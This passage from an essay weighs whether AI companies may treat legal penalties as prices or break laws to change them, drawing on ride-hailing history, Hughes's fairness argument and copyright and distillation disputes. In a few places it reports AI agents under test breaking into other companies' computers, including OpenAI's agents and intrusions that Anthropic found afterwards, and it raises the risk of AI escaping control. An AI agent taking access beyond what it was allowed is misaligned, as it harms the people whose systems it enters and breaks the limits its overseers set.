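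A price rises gradually with use, so a motorist who parks for ten more minutes pays a little more. With a sanction, the cost jumps at the line between legal and illegal conduct. A factory that pays nothing just under an emissions limit faces the full penalty just over it. Since that penalty is usually more than enough to deter, Cooter expected people to respond more to moving the line than to moderately changing the penalty.

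He concluded that officials should charge a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and use a sanction if they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm. A regulator who can meter a turbine's emissions, for example, could charge for every kilogram. A sanction better suits the case of a badly contained AI agent, because the harm it might do is much harder to measure, but it's fairly clear that an agent under test shouldn't be able to break into other companies' computers.

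Cooter classified existing penalties by what they depend on. A price depends on the harm and not on the offender's state of mind, while a sanction is usually heavier for deliberate wrongdoing. By this test, US statutory damages for copyright infringement are at least partly a sanction, because the maximum is higher for wilful infringement. A company can still budget for a sanction as if it were a price, as Uber and Lyft arguably did with fines.

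### A fine that made parents later

People can also mistake a small sanction for a price. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. A teacher had to stay behind when parents came after the four o'clock closing time. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

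The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't tell from their data which is right. The parents' contract didn't say what would happen if they were late too often, so they may have inferred from the announcement of the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. Or they may have thought of the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy.

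The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and the researchers accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced fines. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, attribute the drop to how the town designed and introduced the fines. Officials consulted parents and explained how lateness burdened staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude a child.

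In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and found that fines reduced how late they expected to be. Survey predictions are weaker evidence than the behavior of parents in Haifa, but the French result also suggests that fines need not backfire.

The explanation based on information is probably the more relevant one for AI companies. Their lawyers are unlikely to see a regulator's patience as kindness, as parents might see a teacher's, but they will notice if the worst penalty is always a fine the company can afford. The threat to exclude a child is closer to an injunction that shuts down a data centre than to a fine.

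### Harm that the company never pays for

Some harm is too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs an experiment with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and the experiment is worthwhile for the company if it earns more than that. A bigger penalty makes no difference, because the company would already be bankrupt.

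*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could also cost more than the industry could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a US nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage. Bostrom thinks AI could kill everyone, which would leave nobody to compensate.

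Other harm is hard to trace. If 1,000 people near a data centre develop asthma and its turbines caused 50 of the cases, doctors may be unable to say which 50. Harm from AI agents can also go unnoticed. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three previously unnoticed intrusions. Until that review, Anthropic was very unlikely to have to pay for them.

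A company can also reduce the chance of detection, q, by hiding the evidence. If the penalty is $12 million, cutting q from one in four to one in eight saves the company an average of $1.5 million in penalties. A larger penalty makes concealment more valuable.

A penalty that exceeds what a company gains by breaking the law may still not deter the people who run it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, show that stock-based pay and insurance against personal liability systematically undermine enforcement. They also find that reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations can increase harm, because they make misconduct more profitable.

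### Higher damages, strict liability and compulsory insurance

Defenders of the price view can say that all this shows only that the price is too low or that the wrong people pay it. Courts could award higher damages to make up for undetected violations, which is what dividing by q means in practice. This works best if the chance of detection is reasonably high. If it is one in a thousand, the penalty for $3 million of harm has to be $3 billion, which few companies could pay.

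Another remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. According to Slabe, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals and thinks developers should be strictly liable, as the animals' keepers are. Cooter classed strict liability as a price because a company pays for causing harm, not for falling below a standard. Victims of an AI agent would not have to prove what precautions a competent developer would have taken, but they would still have to find out whose agent it was.

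Legislators could require companies to insure against harm they couldn't afford to compensate. The premium would rise with the risk, so a company would pay for the danger in advance, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect its precautions. But insurance covers losses only up to a limit, and nobody is likely to sell a policy that covers $1 trillion. Insurers also have very few past accidents to help them estimate the risk that an AI system escapes control.

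Weil has proposed a way to charge for disasters that are too large to insure. If a company caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor break-in. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion per test. Since only one test in ten causes a break-in, the court would have to charge $10 billion for each one.

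That would make the company take the larger risk into account before any disaster happened, which is better than waiting for one. But the court would need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that chance. A single award would also take everything the $10 billion company owns.

### Directors can't choose to pay the fine

Corporate law generally doesn't allow directors to have a company break the law, even if doing so would benefit society. Many large US companies are chartered in Delaware, and their charters typically permit them to conduct any lawful business by any lawful means. The State of Delaware explains that a director therefore can't cause a company to violate the law to make a profit.

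Directors who knowingly have their company break the law may be personally liable, and the company can't waive that liability in advance, according to Open Casebook's *Illegality* (2024). Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2018) notes that this protection doesn't extend to knowing violations. Even Milton Friedman, who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits, required it to follow the basic rules of society, as *Illegality* also notes.

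Shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy relied on this duty after an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. They alleged that the board and chief executive knowingly kept breaking safety rules even after a criminal case against the company, according to Quimbee's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. The judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", as quoted in Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co*.

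Directors' duty not to knowingly break the law has limited force. Because directors owe it to the company, shareholders are usually the ones who sue, and they have little reason to if the violation made money. Moon (2026) argues in *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* that Nevada and the Cayman Islands have effectively eliminated directors' duty to monitor and prevent lawbreaking, and have made it hard to sue even over intentional violations. A director who sincerely misreads unsettled law also doesn't breach the duty, because the violation wasn't knowing.

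A defender of the price view could say that Delaware should change its law. Until it does, a director who breaks a rule and has the company pay the fine also wrongs the company, and the fine doesn't remedy that wrong.

### Whether payment settles the matter

Instead of suing OpenAI over the break-in, Hugging Face formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. If OpenAI paid for the entire loss, there would be nothing left to complain about on the view that a legal penalty is a price.

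Slabe disagrees, because damages "only move money between two parties" and don't mark the conduct as wrong. A criminal conviction publicly condemns the company. It can also lead to orders that withdraw a model or put the company on probation with a supervised compliance programme.

Damages can express condemnation too. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that courts convey anger and indignation through punishment as well as through words. A defender of the price view can therefore say that civil courts can condemn a company without a criminal trial. But if she wants them to do so, she no longer regards the penalty as only a price, because buying something at its price isn't wrong.

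Slabe thinks no existing crime squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did, since an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. The article proposes a new offence for companies whose AI systems cause harm above a set threshold. A company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability for damages but not for this crime, because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. If legislators adopted both ideas, any company would pay for the damage its agents did, and a careless one could also be convicted.

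## The view that outdated law is changed by breaking it

Some companies break a rule because they want to get rid of it, rather than treating the penalty as a recurring business expense. Their defenders say that many rules written for an older technology now mainly protect the businesses that still use that technology, and that the surest way to reform such a rule is to let the public try what it forbids.

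Taxis are the standard example. New York City raised the number of taxi permits, known as medallions, from roughly 12,000 to 13,000 over about 75 years. Medallion owners stood to lose a great deal if the city let in more cars, so they lobbied hard against it. Each passenger lost only a few dollars or some time waiting in the rain, which was not worth a political campaign. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) argues that a newcomer can break this kind of deadlock because it profits from giving passengers what they want. Uber put almost 12,000 more cars on New York's streets in four years.

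### Innovation without permission

The principle behind this view is called permissionless innovation. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should have to show that it would do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention is harmless. He thinks the courts can deal with most harms afterwards.

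Thierer allows exceptions, such as uranium and bazookas. He suggests that precaution might make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If the harm had to meet all five conditions, a 1 per cent chance of a disaster would never justify a rule, however large the disaster. He also asks for a cost-benefit analysis in each case, which could support such a rule.

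In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer (2020) goes beyond advising legislators and defends some "technological civil disobedience". He points out that many innovations began as illegal acts. He doubts that legislators will remove obsolete rules on their own, and thinks innovators who evade such rules force officials to reconsider them.

Thierer's definition is broad, since it includes disobeying rules that people find "offensive, confusing, time-consuming, expensive, or perhaps just annoying and irrelevant". Most companies could say that about some rule they have to follow. He accepts formal regulation for more serious risks, but the company that breaks a rule is usually the first to judge how serious the risk is.

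### How to become too big to ban

Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for running a business whose plan depends on changing the law. A business can do this legally. Google, for example, developed self-driving cars expecting to persuade states to allow them on public roads. But many of the best-known examples were more aggressive.

The company first enters a market where the law is unclear, or where it can make the law look unclear. Uber argued that taxi rules didn't apply to it because it was a technology company that connected drivers with passengers. The company then grows as fast as possible, even at a loss, until a ban would anger too many voters. At times Uber cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride.

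Finally, it asks its users to pressure officials. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

To change a law by breaking it, a company needs a product that spreads quickly and frequent contact with users who care enough to act. It helps to have both affluent users, whose views carry more weight with politicians, and lower-income users, whose stories make better advertisements. The penalty also matters. Some states can imprison people for running an unlicensed money transfer business, and Barry and Pollman report that this has made mobile payment companies more cautious.

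City and state laws are easier to change this way than national ones, because campaigns cost less and a company can choose where to fight and survive a few defeats. Politicians are also easier to persuade than judges. Napster, a service for sharing music files, gained users when the record industry sued it, but it lost in federal court and went bankrupt. The makers of video recorders did win a copyright case in the Supreme Court in 1984, but they won on the law rather than on their product's popularity.

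An article from the American Institute for Economic Research compares two start-ups that took legal risks. Square, which let businesses take card payments on a smartphone, operated for years before Illinois ordered it to stop. By then its customers were ready to defend it, and the state quietly dropped the order in 2015. Aereo streamed broadcast television without the networks' consent. The networks sued and won in the Supreme Court, and Aereo went bankrupt soon after.

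### Miami, Philadelphia and the Netherlands

Uber entered Miami in spring 2014. According to Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, Miami-Dade County then required people to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead, and set minimum fares that made competition with taxis impossible. Uber told its drivers that it would cover their fines, and its lawyers fought nearly 5,000 citations over two years, as the Miami Herald reported.

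In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed rules that Uber said would force it to leave. Uber emailed its customers, who complained to the commissioners, and he withdrew the proposal within days. The commission legalised the services in May by nine votes to two, according to the Miami New Times, when nearly $4 million in fines was still unpaid.

Uber eventually settled for $2.4 million in cash, when the full amount was $4.3 million. The county approved the final deals with Uber and its rival Lyft in January 2019, by which time the conduct was no longer illegal (Miami Herald, 2019). Kang says Uber had more than 10,000 drivers in the county. The settlement therefore cost it less than $240 per driver for two years of illegal business, which is too little to keep most companies out of a large city.

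Taxi owners holding about 2,100 medallions sued the county for $1 billion, or roughly $476,000 per medallion, for the medallions' lost value and the business they lost while Uber and Lyft operated illegally, according to CBS News. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because a medallion gave its owner the right to run a taxi but not to keep competitors out.

In Philadelphia, Uber and Lyft defied a court as well as a regulator. Pennsylvania had temporarily legalised their services in July 2016, in time for the Democratic convention, but the services became illegal again on October 1, according to Billy Penn's *Philly ban on UberX and Lyft is off for now* (2016). On October 6 a judge ordered both companies to stop operating. Within hours, they told Billy Penn and other outlets that they would continue.

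Uber and Lyft had some grounds for complaint. Taxi drivers had brought the case against the Philadelphia Parking Authority, and neither company was a defendant, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge orders UberX and Lyft to stop operating in Philadelphia*. The companies defied the order for only about a day before an appeals judge suspended it, although their services were still illegal. Pennsylvania passed a permanent law that November.

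It's hard to say how much the defiance helped. WHYY's *Uber gets reprieve from judge's cease-and-desist, remains illegal* reports that the temporary permission had expired before legislators could approve a new bill, so reform was already on its way. But passengers might have been less vocal if the companies had shut down and waited.

Breaking the law failed to change it in the Netherlands, where national law governs taxi licensing. Uber ran a service there called UberPop, whose drivers had no taxi licence. A Dutch court upheld a ban on it in December 2014, but Uber kept it going until November 2015 and in 2019 agreed to pay about €2.3 million to settle the criminal case. Uber still operated in the country with licensed drivers, so passengers could use the app without anyone breaking the licensing law, though probably with fewer cars and higher fares than UberPop would have offered.

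### What ride-hailing did for riders and everyone else

In The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman says we could judge the strategy by whether a company gets the law it wants, or by whether consumers and others end up better off. Uber did well on the first test in most American cities, but the second is harder to assess.

Cohen, Hahn and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Uber's cheapest service was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it. By their estimate, riders would on average have been willing to pay $26 for a ride that cost them $10. Uber supplied the data and employed some of the researchers, but the study used millions of real choices at different prices, which is better evidence than a survey.

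Erhardt and colleagues found in 2019 that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco grew by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016. They estimated that delays would have grown by 22 per cent without ride-hailing.

Researchers disagree about whether ride-hailing increases or reduces road deaths. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared American cities before and after ride-hailing arrived and found that fatal accidents rose by about 3 per cent. Anderson and Davis, using Uber's own data on where people took rides, concluded in 2021 that it had reduced traffic deaths by 4 per cent, partly because fewer people drove drunk. Anderson and Davis had more detailed data, but claiming to know whether ride-hailing saves lives would still require explaining why the study with the opposite result is wrong.

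Medallion owners lost the most. Kang reports that the price of a New York medallion fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016, and that Chicago's fell from $350,000 to less than $100,000. With about 13,000 medallions, New York's owners lost more than $10 billion on paper. Some of that value had come from keeping competitors out at passengers' expense, so society as a whole lost less than the owners did, but drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion still had to repay their loans.

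These figures measure the effects of ride-hailing, not of breaking the law to introduce it. Crediting Uber's violations with the whole gain assumes that nothing similar would have arrived legally. Austin, Texas, is evidence against that assumption. Uber and Lyft left in 2016 after losing a vote on the city's rules, and a few companies willing to comply took their place. According to Kang, surveys found that most residents had little trouble without Uber and Lyft. But Austin residents already knew what ride-hailing was like, partly because Uber and Lyft had ignored the rules elsewhere.

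### Why it is hard to call this civil disobedience

Thierer's phrase "technological civil disobedience" suggests a comparison with the civil rights movement. In his 1963 letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, Martin Luther King wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and accept the penalty. Philosophers usually add that the aim must be a public one, such as ending an injustice, rather than private gain.

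Uber openly advertised its services and publicly refused to stop them. But it also used a system called Greyball to identify government officials and hide its cars from them in the app. Investors have recommended stealth too. Barry and Pollman quote Marc Andreessen recounting a lawyer's advice that regulators would fight over who got to regulate bitcoin and that the investors' job was to "sneak through the fight". AI developers that downloaded pirated books did not announce it as a protest against copyright. Authors learned about much of the downloading from journalists and lawsuits.

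As for accepting the penalty, Uber paid its drivers' fines, but only after contesting thousands of them and negotiating a discount. Protesters may also defend themselves in court, so contesting the fines doesn't by itself disqualify Uber. The bigger difference is that a protester who goes to jail makes a personal sacrifice that shows how strongly she believes the law is wrong, while a company that pays a fine with its investors' money shows only that it can afford the fine.

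Uber does worst on the third test. When Lyft and another rival began using private drivers, Uber lobbied cities to prosecute them, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Uber reversed its position when it launched the same kind of service in 2012.

A private aim also affects what kind of reform a company seeks. New Jersey used to require carmakers to sell through independent dealers. Tesla won an exception, but it covered only zero-emission vehicle makers that the state had licensed before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. Someone campaigning for customers' freedom to buy directly from any carmaker would have sought a broader exception.

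The philosopher Robert Hughes thinks a company that breaks regulations to change them usually acts unethically, even if it does so openly, because it treats law-abiding competitors unfairly. But a defender of such lawbreaking can drop the comparison with King and still argue that it is useful.

### Kang's case for lawbreaking as a public test

Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that companies like Uber can improve lawmaking by breaking the law, even though he concedes that they are wealthy, act for profit and lack the moral purpose of civil rights protesters. In his view, their lawbreaking lets the public try something that officials might otherwise have banned before anyone had used it. Officials must then decide whether old rules should apply to it, and they have to consider what voters think.

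Breaking a law to change it works something like an informal referendum, which the company can lose. Bird and Lime put rental scooters in American cities without permission and asked their users to protest when officials objected. Many residents thought the scooters were a nuisance, so cities restricted them without much backlash. Airbnb lost support in New York as residents blamed short-term rentals for noise and rising rents.

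Kang limits the argument to cases where how the law applies to a new kind of business is genuinely unclear and elected governments enforce it. Private plaintiffs don't care whether voters like the defendant.

Even within those limits, the referendum isn't always fair. Riders who paid fares below cost were judging Uber at a price it could not offer forever. Companies can also outspend their opponents. In 2015, San Francisco voters rejected a proposal to limit short-term rentals after television carried more than 120 minutes of advertisements against it for every minute in favour.

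Austin raises a more serious problem for Kang. The city held an actual referendum, which Uber and Lyft lost by 56 per cent to 44. Texas legislators later overrode the city's rules and gave the companies the treatment they preferred. Kang mentions this only in a footnote, but it suggests that a company with enough lobbyists can lose a public vote and still get the rules it wants.

### Which AI violations fit the argument

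Chatbots meet the business conditions well. They spread quickly, and many people, from students to executives, use them every day. If a government tried to ban them, their makers could mobilise a large and motivated public. But that public would be defending the chatbot and might not support the violation behind it.

| | Ride-hailing without a taxi licence | Copying books to train AI | Running turbines without a permit | Break-ins by AI agents |
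|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the law unclear? | Often | In part | Sometimes | Hardly |
| Who can enforce it? | Mainly cities and states | Authors and publishers | Regulators and residents | Prosecutors and victims |
| Do users experience what the rule forbids? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does anyone campaign to legalise it? | Yes | Yes | Hardly anyone | No |

Copyright fits this view best. The statutes predate AI, and lawyers disagree about whether training counts as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. AI companies openly ask the government to treat training as fair use. But copyright is national law and authors can sue in federal court, conditions that Barry and Pollman consider unfavourable to this approach. A company's popularity won't help it in court. Even supporters of free experimentation disagree about copyright. *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no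 contracts required"* (2014), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, accepts that fair use needs no permission but argues that it has limits.

Kang's argument is also much weaker here. Uber riders experienced rides without a taxi medallion and could judge whether medallions were worth having. Someone who uses a chatbot can't tell whether its developer bought the books or pirated them. If she likes it, she has learned that AI is useful, but not whether developers should have to ask authors first. She might learn something about that if she could compare the quality and price of a chatbot trained only on licensed books with those of one trained on pirated books. Legislators could arrange such a comparison lawfully, with licences or a supervised trial.

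The view that outdated law is changed by breaking it applies poorly to AI companies that run turbines without a permit. Most of a chatbot's users live far from the data centre and can't vote in its local elections, while the people who breathe the exhaust can. Barry and Pollman describe the opposite case, in which a town relaxes its limits on river pollution because the harm falls on cities downstream. In both cases, popular support is a poor guide to whether a rule is good, because the people who benefit aren't the ones who are harmed. AI companies may be right to ask for faster permits, but running turbines without a permit doesn't show that the pollution limits are outdated.

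The argument doesn't apply to agents that break into other companies' computers. Regulatory entrepreneurship requires a plan to change a law, and nobody wants to make such break-ins legal, least of all AI companies, which have secrets of their own to protect.

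## The view that companies must obey the law while they try to change it

AI companies need the law to protect their computers, their bank accounts and the secrets of how they build their models. Robert Hughes, a philosopher at Rutgers Business School, thinks this obliges them to obey regulations they would rather ignore. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* (2021), he does not object to companies campaigning against a rule, but he thinks they should comply with it until it changes.

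### Why a business can't choose whose rights to respect

His argument has four steps:

1. Every business needs other people to respect its property.
2. It is unfair to demand that respect and refuse to show it to others.
3. The law determines what belongs to whom, and business regulations are part of that law.
4. So a business that breaks those regulations treats other people unfairly.

Few executives would dispute the first two steps. They might reject the third and say that property is a natural right, whereas officials made up the permit requirement. Hughes replies that money and shares exist only because of the law. Much of the world's land has changed hands through force or fraud at some point, so its present owners also have to rely on the law to show that they own it.

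The law also has to define what owners may do with their property. Suppose one person opens a workshop that gives off varnish fumes while a neighbour builds a family home. No universal moral rule determines which of them must give way, so the law has to. Hughes thinks regulations settle similar conflicts between competitors. A bar that sells alcohol to underage customers takes business from bars that turn them away. Parents in Pennsylvania who pour wine for their 20-year-old at home also break the drinking-age law, but they don't take business from anyone.

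Calling the bar's conduct a violation of property rights is a stretch, and Hughes admits that its competitors may be unable to sue. But the conduct is still unfair, because the other bars accept a cost to follow the rule and the lawbreaker profits from their compliance. A company that runs turbines without a permit profits in the same way from rivals that wait for theirs.

Hughes's argument gives little reason to object to violations that seem merely technical, such as filing a form a day late, if they bring no advantage and take nothing from anyone. But a company that breaks a rule to develop AI faster is counting on an advantage. If the violation puts it months ahead, the company can't easily claim that no one else was affected.

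In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes argues that businesspeople must obey laws that define rights to resources, even if their business fails as a result. Rivals that break the law have less reason to complain when a company does the same, but Hughes doesn't think their conduct releases the company from this duty. He allows that fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking other kinds of law.

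### Unjust laws and the three conditions

Hughes does not think people must obey every law. A restaurant that served Black and white customers together in a segregated town might have won business from law-abiding competitors, and he would say it deserved to. Defenders of segregation relied on unjustified beliefs about race or wanted the government to favour their own group, and Hughes counts neither as a reasonable defence.

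His exception also covers some much less serious laws. In 2014 France banned certain car services from showing customers where their cars were before they booked, and made drivers return to base between rides unless they had another reservation. Hughes sees no purpose in these rules except to protect taxi companies. A company that broke them would have a better excuse than one that broke a rule on vehicle safety or pollution.

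A company's belief that a rule is unjust isn't enough to justify breaking it. Many people think AI companies owe their wealth to writers they never paid, and someone who believed this might feel entitled to copy a company's secret model files. If the company wants her to respect its legal rights despite her opinion of them, it has to respect other people's legal rights despite its own opinion.

Hughes concludes that a business has a conclusive duty to obey a regulation, one that other moral reasons don't outweigh, if three conditions all hold:

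- The business relies on property rights that are large or legally complex.
- Well-informed people can reasonably defend the regulation in good faith.
- The business can seek to change the regulation through a democratic process, even a flawed one.

Frontier AI companies clearly meet the first condition. Most rules on copyright, pollution and computer security meet the second, though some of their details may not. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a company that fails one may still have other reasons to obey.

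The third condition is meant to address a company that says it would let others break laws for the sake of reform. Hughes accepts that this position is consistent, but thinks it denies other people a say. He imagines Jane, who believes that walkers should be free to cross private land. She starts crossing it and encourages others to do the same. Landowners can't watch every field, so a small minority can make the trespass law useless even if most people want to keep it. Hughes thinks Jane should put her case to the public first.

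The objection is weaker when lawbreakers eventually persuade the legislature to change the law. Uber's campaign in Miami ended with a county commission vote, so elected officials did decide. AI companies, however, copied millions of books before a court had ruled on whether this was legal, and most authors had no chance to object until afterward.

Breaking a rule can also make officials less willing to listen to a company that wants to change it. Hughes quotes research on Uber's failed campaign in the Netherlands, where the ministry did not regard the company as "a legitimate partner" for writing new rules while its unlicensed service was still running.

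Hughes leaves emergencies aside, but accepts that people may break even a just law to save life or limb. A company persuaded by Bostrom's argument from delay might claim this exception, but its situation differs from that of someone driving an injured passenger to hospital. The driver has no time to ask permission, and her emergency is over when she arrives. An AI company has years to ask legislators for an exemption, and it wants one for its ordinary business. If a specific emergency arose, such as an outbreak that only an unapproved model could help contain, the company's situation would be much closer to the driver's.

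### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Other philosophers base the duty to obey the law on democracy. Hughes mentions Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano. In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron argues that people need common rules even though they disagree about what those rules should be, and that voting gives them a rule while counting each person's opinion equally. Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that someone who disobeys the result of a vote because she is sure she is right treats her judgement as superior to her fellow citizens'.

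Suppose a state restricts tests of AI agents because its legislators estimate a 1 in 100 chance of a serious attack each year, while a company estimates 1 in 10,000. The company may well be right, since it knows its own systems better than legislators do. It can publish its data and testify. If it ignores the restriction instead, it uses its own estimate to decide how much danger everyone else has to live with.

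A company's expertise is a good reason for legislators to listen to it. The company could go further and argue that we don't vote on facts, and that experts should make technical decisions. But people can agree on the probability of an attack and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and their employer has money at stake.

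There is also a practical danger in letting each company decide. Suppose a safety rule is sound, but each of ten companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it can safely break the rule. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If each company decides for itself whether to break the law, the most optimistic one sets the risk for everybody, even if all of them are careful and sincere. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Real companies share information and biases, so their mistakes aren't independent, and an estimate of the risk that assumes they are would differ from the real figure. A single binding rule still avoids the problem.

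Theories like Waldron's and Christiano's generally assume that democracy works well, according to Hughes. He wants his own argument to apply to actual governments.

### When legislators listen to the wealthy

Critics of almost any regulation can say that lobbyists wrote it. Hughes takes this objection seriously. He thinks that if officials listen only to donors, business leaders and people with a large media platform, the people they ignore may be justified in disobeying an unjust law to undermine it. If regulators write whatever the highest bidder wants, defying their rules doesn't disrespect fellow citizens.

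But people who do get a hearing can't use the same excuse. Hughes applies this to Uber in Philadelphia. Medallion owners had a strong influence on the taxi regulator there, but Uber could still have gone to the state legislature, and in 2014 it hired David Plouffe, Barack Obama's former campaign manager.

The leading AI companies have at least as much access. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) records the case the company made in a British government consultation. OpenAI also publishes its own policy agenda, and the US government sided with it in its copyright dispute with the New York Times.

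A frontier company therefore can't excuse breaking the law by complaining that money corrupts lawmaking, because it is one of the parties with money. On Hughes's argument, people who live beside a data centre and can't get an official to return their calls could have a better excuse for blocking the access road than the company has for running turbines without a permit. A three-person start-up would fall somewhere between the two, because it has little political influence but may still depend on the law to protect its patents, investors' money and other interests.

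### When the law is unclear or differs between countries

A duty to obey the law gives companies little guidance when it is unclear what the law requires. Hughes thinks Uber may have been justified in starting its Philadelphia service in 2014, while it could argue in good faith that the taxi rules didn't apply. He thinks Uber lost that justification in 2015, when a court ruled that the rules did apply.

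American copyright law on AI training is still unsettled. Two federal judges sided with developers on fair use in 2025. A federal appeals court later ruled against a defunct legal research start-up, but it stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expect to test the reach of that reasoning almost immediately. The New York Times's case against OpenAI was still undecided in September 2026, when Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that the newspaper wanted the judge to follow binding precedents from higher courts rather than the recent rulings.

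A company that trains on lawfully bought books in these conditions isn't defying the law. But Hughes's treatment of Uber doesn't fully apply to AI companies. A car service that loses in court can stop the next day, and its advantage soon fades. An AI company that loses can stop copying, but it keeps the model it has already trained unless the court orders otherwise. It therefore has more reason than a car service to seek a licence or a ruling before it starts.

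Companies that operate worldwide also face different laws in different places. The European Union has no single fair-use doctrine like the American one (Fortune, 2024). A company can usually still obey the law everywhere it operates by following the stricter rule or staying out of a market. For example, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary published OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under EU rules, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

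Hughes's reasoning suggests that a company is obliged to obey the law wherever it relies on the law to protect its business. His full argument also requires that the company have some way to influence the law, which is harder to find in an authoritarian state. If one country required what another prohibited, and the company couldn't leave either, it couldn't use his conditions to decide which law to break.

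### Copying books and protecting chatbots

AI companies' own legal claims are a good test of whether they show others the respect they demand. They train their models on text that other people wrote, but some of them object to distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the answers of their stronger one.

In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI defends its training by appealing to the public interest. It describes fair use as a matter of "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone" and accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday at the expense of progress that benefits everyone". It also argues that training does not replace the original works or harm the market for them. According to Axios, the Times says AI products do create substitutes for its journalism.

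OpenAI sounds different when it discusses its rivals. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" (Taipei Times, 2026). In September it accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

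Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects that the companies broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on commercial access from China. It also warns that the copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

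Many readers were unsympathetic, because Anthropic had settled with authors over pirated books five months earlier. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "How the turn tables." *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in Chinese state media, quotes a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

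To see whether the companies' positions are consistent, we can apply some principles they might appeal to.

| Copying is acceptable if… | Training on bought books | Downloading pirated books | Distilling through fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| it benefits enough people | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| the copier obtained the material lawfully and honestly | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
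| it doesn't cost the owner sales | Disputed | Wrong | Wrong |
| the owner's terms allow it | Depends on the terms | Wrong | Wrong |
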